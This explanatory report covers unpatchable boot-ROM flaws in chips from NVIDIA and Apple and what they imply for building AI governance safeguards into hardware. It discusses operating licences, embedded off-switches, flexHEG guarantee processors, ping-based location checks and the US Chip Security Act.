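# What unpatchable chip flaws teach about building AI safeguards into hardware

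## What is fixed when a chip is made, and what can still be changed

An unpatchable chip flaw is a mistake in a chip's circuits, or in code that the manufacturer set permanently into them, that no later update can remove. Most computer faults can be fixed with an update. For example, a company that finds a bug in its operating system writes a correction and sends it out over the internet. But a factory prints a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and what it prints stays there for the life of the device. Manufacturers deliberately put some of their most important security code into that permanent part. Their reasons and mistakes now matter for AI policy because several proposals would build rules about the use of AI chips into the chips themselves.

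### How a chip starts

When a phone or server starts, its processor has to load an operating system from storage, which an attacker may have tampered with. The usual protection is secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. A signature is a number that the vendor computes from the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since.

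Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes one such sequence. The main processor starts with the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs at power-on. The factory builds this code into the silicon, and nobody can change it afterwards. The boot ROM contains Apple's public key, which the processor uses to check the signature on iBoot, a small program that loads the operating system. The processor runs iBoot only if the signature is valid. iBoot then checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. Devices with an A9 or earlier processor have another loading stage between the boot ROM and iBoot. If a stage fails to load or pass its check, the owner has to connect the device to a computer and restore it to factory settings. The modem and the Secure Enclave, a separate protected processor that limits access to the user's data, each have their own secure boot.

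The order matters because a check is only as reliable as the code that performs it. If an attacker replaces iBoot, the replacement can skip the check on the kernel, and then even a sound signature on the kernel gives no protection. Trust in the kernel therefore depends on iBoot, and trust in iBoot depends on the boot ROM. Nothing runs before the boot ROM that could check it, so Apple's description of this first code as "implicitly trusted" is accurate.

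A root of trust is the part of a chip that every later security check relies on and that nothing else checks. The US standards institute NIST reasons in *Roots of Trust* (2016) that these parts must be secure by design because everything else relies on them. It adds that designers put many of them in hardware to keep malicious software from tampering with them.

AI chips now start in much the same way. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the process for two generations of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models). Each GPU has a key in its fuses, which are one-time-writable bits that manufacturers use for keys, settings and version counters. The root of trust on the chip verifies that key to establish the GPU's identity, then verifies the firmware, the low-level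 code that runs on the chip. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents any change to that firmware until the next reset. According to NVIDIA, these protections arrived in stages, with authenticated firmware in the Volta V100 chip, encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old firmware over the next two generations, and the on-chip root of trust only in Hopper.

### Firmware, enclaves and attestation

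Vendors can usually replace firmware with a signed update, but NIST observes that manufacturers often install firmware permanently and that a device may receive few or no updates in its lifetime. Processors also contain microcode, instructions that vendors can update to change how some of the processor's operations behave, within the limits of the existing circuits.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. The typical user is a company that rents computers from a cloud provider and does not want the provider to see its data. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA aims to stop the host machine from reading or altering anything inside the protected area, and to resist "basic" physical attacks. They place sophisticated ones out of scope.

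A customer at a distance still needs some way to tell that the protection is on. By the end of an ordinary start-up, as Nertney and Mandakolathur point out, the operator has validated a good deal of software but has simply assumed that the hardware vendors "did the right thing". Attestation is the extra step that supplies evidence. It is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open specification for a root of trust in data-centre processors, GPUs and storage devices, shows how the statement comes about:

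1. The chip computes a fingerprint, or measurement, of the code and settings with which it starts.
2. It signs these measurements with an attestation key, a secret unique to that chip.
3. It sends them to an outside party, who compares them with the expected values.

Anyone who steals the attestation key can forge attestations. Under Caliptra, the fuses hold the seed of the chip's secret identity, the keys for checking firmware, and the record of firmware versions. Much of the chip's security therefore depends on a small number of bits that the manufacturer writes once.

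In speculative execution, a processor starts work before it has determined whether the work is needed, so that it does not sit idle. If the work proves unnecessary, the processor discards the result, but the work can still leave traces of secret data.

### Why the first layer cannot change

A route that lets the vendor update code is also one that an attacker can try to use, which is a reason to ship some code that can't be updated. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of weaknesses in software and hardware, and its entry *CWE-1326* lists the lack of an unchangeable root of trust as a weakness. An attacker who can modify the root can run their own code, and every later check will then accept it. Even if the boot code is in read-only memory, an attacker who can rewrite the public key can get around it. MITRE therefore says that the code, the key (or a fingerprint of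 it) and the settings that turn on secure boot should all be in memory that nobody can write to again. One of its examples is a deliberately faulty chip design from a 2019 hardware-security contest, in which the designers had left a way to write to the boot memory, and the repair was to remove that write access.

If the boot ROM accepted only signed updates from the vendor, the code that checks the signatures would become the new first layer, with the same problem. MITRE's *CWE-1310* lists the inability to patch ROM code as a weakness too. It recommends a secure way to apply patches at the next start-up, and small patches that the manufacturer or the owner writes into fuses. MITRE rates both as only moderately effective. Fuses limit the size and number of patches, and some of the hardware initialisation and signature checking will remain unpatchable.

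Intel engineers submitted both entries to MITRE on the same day in April 2020. One lists a changeable root of trust as a weakness, and the other lists ROM code that can't be patched. A design can avoid both weaknesses if its permanent core is small and everything above it accepts authenticated updates. But some permanent core always remains, and a mistake in it can't be fixed after the chip is made.

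### Four degrees of repair

Flaws in software that a machine loads from storage are the easiest to fix, because an update replaces the faulty code. For example, a flaw made public in October 2025 let someone with physical access bypass BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. GCVE's vulnerability database entry *CWE-1310 Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code* lists the affected Windows versions only up to particular build numbers, so an owner can remove the flaw by installing a later build. The database still files this flaw under ROM that cannot be patched, which shows that such labels are a poor guide to whether a fix exists.

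A second group of flaws can be fixed with new firmware or microcode, without replacing the hardware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that version 1.6.0 of the firmware for one line of Hopper servers might cause a GPU to lose its connection to the rest of the machine during start-up in one protected mode, and directs users to version 1.7.0. But such an update may be hard to undo, because customers who use the security features and have moved to version 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier.

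Other flaws stay in the chip, and the owner can only avoid them by giving up some speed or features. In January 2011 Intel discovered that some of the disk connections on a new support chip, code-named Cougar Point, could degrade over time. It stopped shipments, but computer makers asked for the chip anyway, and Intel (2011) agreed to supply it for machines that the fault would not affect. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Shipping Revised Cougar Point Next Week* (2011) reported that these were closed notebook designs and desktops with a separate card for extra disk connections. Engineers call this a mitigation, meaning a change that limits the harm from a flaw without removing it. Mitigations for flaws in speculative execution often slow the chip.

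Finally, some flaws can be fixed only by making new chips. The public exploit checkm8 uses one such flaw, in the boot ROM of older iPhones. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for vulnerability reports, knew of only one remedy that guarantees immunity, which was to use a device with a different chip.

"Unpatchable" covers both flaws that owners can only avoid and flaws that only a new chip can fix, because an update can't remove either kind from the chip. The two differ greatly in practice, and the difference depends on how the chip is used as well as on the flaw. A notebook maker who never needed the weak connections on Cougar Point could keep using the chip indefinitely, but a desktop owner who needed all of them had to have it replaced.

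An unpatchable flaw is also not necessarily easy to exploit. An attacker needs physical access to the phone to use checkm8, a restart undoes the changes, and the data that the Secure Enclave protects stays inaccessible without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. Hatleback and colleagues gave checkm8 a base severity score of 5.6 out of 10. An ordinary software bug that can be exploited over the internet may well do more damage before its patch arrives. However, the need for physical access offers less protection when a safeguard has to hold against the machine's owner.

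### How long new silicon takes

To correct a chip, engineers have to find the fault, change the design and test the change. The factory then needs new masks, the stencils used to print each layer, and has to process new wafers. *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, Yinug's 2021 article for the US Semiconductor Industry Association, reports that making a finished wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, with up to 1,400 steps. Assembly, testing and packaging can add 6 weeks, so a customer may wait 26 weeks for a chip whose design already works. A redesign adds to that time. According to Yinug, bringing production up to good yields and volumes takes around 24 weeks.

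A fault can be fixed faster if engineers need to change only the metal wiring in the chip's upper layers and can leave the transistors underneath alone. Intel's repair of its Cougar Point chip was about as quick as such repairs get. Intel announced the fault on 31 January 2011 and expected to deliver corrected chips in late February, with full volume in April. It then brought the first shipments forward to 14 February, and the new version differed by what Intel called a minor change to a metal layer, according to Tom's Hardware. The whole repair took longer than those two weeks, because Intel had already corrected the design and begun manufacturing when it announced the fault. Although computers with the chip had been shipping only since 9 January, Intel estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $700 million.

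NVIDIA's Blackwell took longer. The company unveiled the chip in March 2024 and planned to ship it in the second quarter, according to Reuters. In early August, Fortune (2024) relayed a report that a design flaw would delay the chip by three months or more, with no big shipments until the first quarter of 2025. Later that month, NVIDIA acknowledged that it had changed a mask to improve the yield, the share of usable chips from each wafer, according to another Fortune (2024) article. The fix altered the top metal layers and the chip's external contacts. TechSpot said such a revision typically takes about three months and expected mass production of the corrected chips to start in late October. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault". The flaw was a manufacturing problem in chips that still worked, and NVIDIA fixed it before large shipments began, so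 there was no installed base to replace.

Once engineers have diagnosed a fault, they can reasonably plan on about three months to get the first corrected chips if changing the wiring is enough. If the change goes deeper and the factory has to start from bare wafers, they can plan on half a year or more. Machines already in use keep the flaw until someone replaces the hardware.

### Why AI safeguards are proposed for this layer

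The case for putting AI safeguards into chips starts from the fact that chips are hard to copy, unlike data and algorithms, which people can duplicate and share around the world (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). A few companies dominate the supply, including NVIDIA in design and TSMC in fabrication. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule that applied only to them would leave nearly all other computing alone. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into an AI chip or its board to verify or enforce rules about the chip's use. It might report where the chip is or what it has computed, or it might require an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip slows down or stops. An owner who disliked such a rule could remove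 it from ordinary software, but would find that much harder if the chip's root of trust enforced it. Building the safeguard into hardware also makes it slow to introduce and correct. Because of the long lead times, O'Gara and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop these mechanisms before governments know which of them, if any, they will want to use.

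## Stating what the safeguard must do and whom it must resist

Some proposed safeguards only report to an outside party, who decides what to do, while others enforce a rule directly. A designer has to choose between the two early, because an enforcing safeguard has to hold even against an owner who doesn't care whether anyone notices the tampering.

### Operating licences

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date. Where a rule requires it, the module would also check that the chip has a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If a check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

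The same module would let the vendor force repairs. If someone found a flaw in the firmware, the module would block the chip until its owner installed the corrected version. But this works only for code that the module checks. The code that checks the module's first signature, and the public key it uses, are a root of trust. If either is wrong, the module can't force a repair on itself.

A 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, describes a similar scheme called offline licensing. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a GPU under this scheme would fall to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expired. Kulp and colleagues compare the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that switches chip features on and off by licence.

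Much of the hardware that a licence needs, such as secure boot and attestation, is already in NVIDIA's Hopper H100 chip. CNAS therefore suggests starting with a firmware update that adds an early form of licence to exported chips. The licence rule would then be easy to change, and only the boot code and keys already in the chip would be permanent. However, NVIDIA doesn't claim that these features resist sophisticated physical attacks, and a licence has to resist an attacker who owns the chip and can take it to a laboratory.

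### Thousands of locks on one chip

Physical attacks on a single weak point are also the worry of Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, who had earlier proposed a licence in firmware. The newer design spreads thousands of small, independent security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as some of the addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

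1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once, and the chip passes this to the authorising body, probably through the owner.
2. The authorising body signs the number with its private key and returns the result as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds to a stored usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic that it controls.

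The allowance also starts from zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie chose expiring permission instead of a stop command because nobody can reliably send a command to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

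A block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Almost all of this design is permanent. Petrie puts the public keys in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents are part of the pattern the factory prints. If the keys were instead written into one-time-programmable memory after manufacture, someone could set them wrongly, by accident or on purpose. The chip's firmware only carries messages to and from the blocks, and their security doesn't depend on it. An attacker who opens the chip finds no secret to steal, because the private key stays with the authorising body.

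The large number of blocks helps against an attacker who has to defeat them physically, one after another, but not against a mistake in the block's design, which the factory prints thousands of times on every chip. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip. One kind uses a stored counter in place of random numbers, another uses secret keys shared with the authorising body, and a third uses no cryptography at all. The third kind would hold 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of them. After five years the licences would have revealed about half of the bits, and guessing the rest of a new licence would still take about a year at one attempt per second.

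The private key that authorises the chips is a weak point outside the hardware. Anyone who stole it could license every chip with the matching public key, which no update could change. If all copies of the private key were lost, those chips would stop working permanently. Petrie proposes dividing control of the key among several parties, keeping backups in different places, and using different keys for different batches of chips. But a new key in mask ROM requires a new mask, so the designer would have to choose the number of keys before production starts.

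### A processor that checks the rules

A fixed circuit can enforce only the rule its designers had in mind. In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose hardware whose rules can change. A guarantee processor would monitor how the owner uses the accelerator (the AI chip) and check that use against a set of rules. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. For example, the processor could issue a signed certificate that a training run had stayed under a limit, without revealing anything else about the model. It would accept new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved them.

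The strongest version, called the interlock design, routes all data entering or leaving the accelerator through the guarantee processor, so nobody has to trust what the accelerator reports about its work. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, so that it can check samples of the accelerator's work. They suggest building the processor into the network card, which data-centre operators can already buy from different makers. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the accelerator.

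FlexHEG makes the rules easy to change, but the circuits of the guarantee processor, the code that checks its updates and the enclosure remain fixed. Ansari considers one processor inside one enclosure easier to protect physically than thousands of blocks spread over a chip's surface, but also a single point of failure. As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne propose installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority vote. The vote could catch an error in one manufacturer's circuits, but all three processors would run the same instructions and share any mistake in them.

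### Checking location by signal delay

Location checks need the least built into permanent silicon. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer.

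The servers and measuring software can be replaced, but the chip's secret key and the root of trust that protects it are permanent. Anyone with a copy of the key could answer on the chip's behalf from a permitted country. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a version entirely in software looks feasible and fairly cheap on chips in the near future. According to Ansari, IAPS estimated that setting up and maintaining a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. IAPS considers the method harder to fool than GPS and less precise, though precise enough for export controls.

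*Tracking AI Chips*, a more recent assessment by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, is more reserved. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in September 2026. The report evaluates whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

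CSET recommends a central system of signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It expects the system to have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, produce leads for investigators, and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It says regulators should at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria, and impose a particular one only after testing. One body should know the intended location of every chip, even after several resales.

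The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. This is good evidence about the relative cost of the two methods, within the limits of a simulation. It is weaker evidence about how many smuggled chips either would find, because nobody knows how many there are. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the smuggling is hidden. The true total would be twice what investigators have seen if 50% is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is.

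### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for exported AI chips. As first introduced in May 2025, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) presents security mechanisms as a way to detect smuggling and so allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March 2026 that it had advanced the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the vote on the rewritten text as 42 to 0.

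*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses of the committee's version. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip a company exports. As far as practicable, the mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". It can be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic audits at the customer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and location signals as the options. As its headline indicates, the industry disputes whether tracking would work.

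Another rule, also due within a year, would require a report to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted location, or when there is evidence of tampering.

The Act's first-year clause limits the Secretary to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, which in practice means inspections, or software and firmware on existing chips, rather than new hardware. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more in which it could choose to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and a requirement for new hardware might not come until December 2030. Rehman objects that this is far too slow, and that "periodic" audits would let owners prepare, unlike random or short-notice ones. The second objection is more serious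 for anyone relying on inspections, although the department could still make its audits unannounced.

As of 4 December 2026, the Act was not yet law. Lawmakers moved in July to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote for the technology news site Paktechstan that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text of the defence bill could appear within days. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. Nvidia has announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence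 software, which can track chips for government audits.

### How ready the designs are

Ansari reviewed the research on 20 hardware-level mechanisms, of which seven monitor chip use, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated each mechanism as "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering but no basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible but without a working prototype) or "speculative".

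| Proposal | Part that no update can change | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Security module with licences (CNAS) | The module's first code and public key | Near-term on existing security hardware; requires R&D to resist determined attackers |
| Offline licensing (RAND) | Boot code and keys already in the chip, if the licence is in firmware | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches (Petrie) | Every security block, including its public keys | Requires R&D |
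| FlexHEG (Petrie and Aarne) | The guarantee processor's circuits, its first code and the enclosure | Requires R&D |
| Location by signal delay (IAPS, CSET) | The chip's secret key and its root of trust | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |

The only measures ready for enforcement or verification today are administrative or physical, such as export controls, cloud providers' control of accounts and on-site inspections. Ansari's review found that treaties would depend most on the least mature mechanisms. Ansari based the maturity ratings on published descriptions rather than hardware tests, so they are weak evidence of how well a mechanism would survive an attack. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

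CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop its design. According to Ansari, it allowed another four years for the new chips to spread widely. The total is five and a half to eight years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer begins work. The two estimates are not independent, because Aarne worked on both reports. Petrie and Aarne also wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. That deadline now leaves time only for the faster routes, such as adding hardware to existing servers or changing firmware.

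### Three kinds of owner

AI safeguards built into hardware have to hold against the machine's owner, who can disconnect the machine, open it and work on it for months. Most computer security instead protects the owner from other people. CNAS distinguishes settings that are minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. It uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation.

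A cooperative owner accepts the rule and has little to gain from breaking it. An example is a large cloud provider that operates under domestic law and would find it hard to hide a serious attack on its own chips. With such an owner, the safeguard mainly has to withstand mistakes, network intruders and dishonest customers. Petrie and Aarne think software that relies on an existing TEE may be good enough in this case, although researchers sometimes find serious TEE flaws that can be exploited without physical access.

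A covert owner would cheat if nobody found out. This might be a company that under-reports its training runs, or a government that has signed a treaty and wants to keep its partners. The prospect of discovery can deter such an owner, so it may be enough for tampering to leave a mark. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras of the kind that nuclear inspectors use. They acknowledge that some of the older seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that anyone could do so unnoticed across a large part of a data centre. Random sampling supports their view. If an owner has tampered with 5% of the chips, inspectors who examine 60 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. This assumes that the seals work and that the owner can't swap the chips before the visit.

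An openly hostile owner no longer cares whether anyone discovers tampering. A buyer of smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors is in this position from the day the chips arrive, and a government is in it once it leaves a treaty and keeps its hardware. A tamper-evident seal won't deter these owners, because nobody will see that it is broken or be able to act on it.

The owner's resources matter too. Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-governmental groups, and nation-states. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret non-governmental project with a budget of $1 billion, and the aim is to keep it from using more than 10,000 chips without permission. A state that has the chips is harder to resist, because it may have had people inside the chip's design or manufacture and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. A specification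 should therefore state how much the adversary can spend and whether it minds getting caught.

### One break for every chip, or one break per chip

The security researcher Chris Rohlf distinguishes between a flaw that defeats every chip at once and one that costs an attacker more for each chip. If finding the flaw costs *F* and applying it costs *v* per chip, the average cost over *n* chips is *F*/*n* + *v*. As *n* grows, this average falls towards *v*.

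To take invented figures, suppose an unlocked chip is worth $30,000 to its owner and finding either kind of flaw costs $20 million. Exploiting the first flaw costs $10 of labour per chip, and exploiting the second costs $40,000 per chip in laboratory work and spoilt parts.

| Chips unlocked | Average cost, flaw shared by all chips | Average cost, flaw paid for chip by chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,010 | $240,000 |
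| 1,000 | $20,010 | $60,000 |
| 100,000 | $210 | $40,200 |

Neither attack is worth the money for a hundred chips. The attack on the shared flaw becomes worthwhile at about 670 chips, and at 100,000 it costs almost nothing per chip. The other attack always loses money, although an owner with strategic reasons might accept the loss.

A designer can use the same arithmetic to set a target. An adversary with Petrie's $1 billion could still unlock about 24,500 chips at $40,000 each. To keep the number below 10,000, unlocking each chip would have to cost about $98,000, over three times the chip's value in this example. Petrie gives no such figure, but it can be calculated from the budget and the 10,000-chip limit.

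A flaw that requires physical access can still be easy to exploit on many devices. Someone using checkm8, the exploit for older iPhones, must have each phone in hand, but the same flaw is in the boot ROM of every affected phone, so attacking another one takes little extra work. Sharing a secret across chips creates a similar problem, because an attacker who extracts it from one chip doesn't have to repeat the work for the others. Petrie therefore recommends that any secrets on a chip be unique to that chip.

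Petrie and Aarne describe a similar danger in a version of flexHEG in which opening the enclosure destroys a key. Without the key, the chip could no longer decrypt the firmware it needs to run. But if all the chips use the same firmware, an attacker needs to obtain it only once, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Each enclosure would still cost money to open, but destroying the key would no longer prevent any of the chips from being used afterward.

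### Where evidence is enough and where the chip has to stop

Tamper evidence is enough for safeguards that only report, as long as someone can act on the report. Petrie and Aarne accept a tamper-evident enclosure for flexHEG when its job is to verify what an owner has already done. Location checks have an advantage because inspectors can learn that something is wrong without reaching the chip. If the chip stops replying, or replies too slowly, they already have a lead, although the chip keeps working in the meantime. The reporting rule in the Chip Security Act would also treat such a failure as a lead.

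When a promise concerns future use, the safeguard must prevent tampering, because detecting it is not enough. An owner who has agreed not to train models above a certain size could keep the agreement for years and then remove the guarantee hardware in full view. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can reach the processor or its keys. Similar enclosures exist for small cryptographic devices. At the time of their report, four devices on sale, all from IBM or Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off far more heat. Nobody outside government knows how well these enclosures would resist an attack by a state.

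Operating licences also need prevention if they are to stop chips in hostile hands. CNAS proposes adding it in stages, starting with licences in firmware, then tamper-evident hardware where inspectors can visit occasionally, and later hardware that is close to tamper-proof. CNAS's firmware stage and RAND's offline licensing suit cooperative owners and perhaps the less determined covert ones. Petrie's security blocks are meant to prevent use even without an enclosure, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie would still add an enclosure where possible. A location check can also prevent use if the designer combines it with a licence, so that a chip stops when its location can't be verified.

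Ansari argues that the right standard for all such hardware is tamper evidence backed by inspection, as in nuclear verification, rather than absolute tamper resistance. This is reasonable for a treaty whose members continue to admit inspectors, but it doesn't suit the smuggled chips that worry Congress, because inspectors can't get to them.

An enclosure that prevents tampering by destroying the chip can also destroy a working chip in a false alarm. If each of a million chips had such an enclosure, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, false alarms would destroy a thousand working chips a year, worth $30 million at the price assumed above. A false alarm from a tamper-evident seal would require only a visit from an inspector.

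## Choosing what to put in read-only memory

Once a designer knows what a safeguard must do and which owners it has to resist, they must then decide how much of it to make permanent. Since 2018, researchers have published serious flaws in the boot ROMs of three groups of widely sold chips, one from NVIDIA and two from Apple.

### The Tegra X1 flaw

The Tegra X1 is an NVIDIA processor for small devices. According to Sophos, by November 2015 NVIDIA was selling it on the Jetson TX1, a board for robots, scanners and other devices that run AI. The chip was also used in Google's Pixel C tablet, NVIDIA's Shield media box and Nintendo's Switch console, which went on sale in March 2017.

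On 24 April 2018, researchers disclosed a memory-handling error in the USB recovery mode of the Nvidia Tegra X1's boot ROM. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* lists some Tegra processors released before 2016 as affected. Anyone holding such a device could get past secure boot and run their own code, but nobody could exploit the flaw remotely. SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) reported that Katherine Temkin, one of the researchers, installed Linux on a Switch to demonstrate the flaw. Nintendo lost control over what software the consoles ran, but it still controlled its online service and could ban players who used pirated games there.

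According to Temkin, the factory can make small corrections to this boot ROM, but nobody can add one after the device has left. The corrections go into fuses, and the factory also blows the fuse that permits further writing, according to a forum post quoted in HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks*. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) reported that by 10 July 2018, 11 weeks after the disclosure, hackers were finding new consoles that resisted the exploit. But nearly 20 million older consoles still had the flaw, according to TechRadar. Nintendo was selling just under 2 million a quarter at the time (Fortune, 2018), so correcting the production line on the day of the disclosure would have spared only about 1.7 million consoles, less than a tenth of the total.

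Cisco used the same chip in some of its video-conferencing equipment, and it was able to protect machines that customers were already using. In June, Cisco (2018) released an update that permanently disables the recovery mode. The faulty code is still in the chip, but going back to older software doesn't restore the mode that exposed it. Customers had good reason to install the update, and Cisco installed it itself on the units it managed through the cloud. Some Switch owners, however, wanted a hackable console, and a well-known Switch hacker reminded them not to update.

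Toradex, which makes computer modules, planned no action. Its *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) explains that the flaw matters only to customers who use secure boot.

### Two flaws in Apple's chips

The exploit checkm8 became public on 27 September 2019. It works on devices with Apple's A5 to A11 chips, including the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X and some iPads, Apple Watches and Apple TVs. The oldest of these devices, the iPad 2, went on sale in March 2011, and Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which has an A11 chip, when the exploit appeared. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions.

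An error in how the boot ROM managed its memory let someone with physical access to the device run any code at start-up, though only until the next restart and without reaching the data protected by the Secure Enclave. Apple could not fix the chips it had already sold, but the A12, on sale since September 2018, did not have the flaw. The exploit was later found to bypass the security chips in some Macs as well, according to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026).

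The A12 turned out to have a different flaw. On 18 June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for the A12 and A13 and for two related chips in the Apple Watch and HomePod mini. Apple used the A12 and A13 in the iPhone XS, XR and 11, among other products. The exploit uses a fault in the USB hardware and a wrong memory-protection setting to let someone with physical access run their own code before the operating system loads. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit*, it doesn't work on the A11, because the boot code compensates for the hardware fault, or on the A14 and later, because the memory protection is set correctly.

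9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* reported that the exploit does not compromise the Secure Enclave, so passcodes and encrypted user data remain safe. Paradigm Shift warns that control of the boot ROM opens new ways to attack the enclave, though nobody has demonstrated one. MacRumors and TechSpot reported that the exploit's changes survive a restart, but VPN Central's *Unpatchable usbliter8 Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* reported that the developers describe it in their repository as "tethered", which normally means that someone has to run it again after each restart. The developers' description is better evidence because they wrote the exploit.

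Paganini (2026) reports in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* that Apple worked with the researchers on the timing of the disclosure but had published no advisory by the next day. Paganini advises organisations to list the affected devices used in sensitive roles, replace them sooner than planned, and control who can handle them.

### How late the flaws came to light

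| Flaw | First affected chip on sale | First chip without the flaw | Public disclosure | From first sale to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1 | By November 2015 | 2016 (Tegra X2) | April 2018 | At least 2 years 5 months |
| checkm8 | March 2011 | September 2018 (A12) | September 2019 | 8 years 6 months |
| usbliter8 | September 2018 | October 2020 (A14) | June 2026 | 7 years 9 months |

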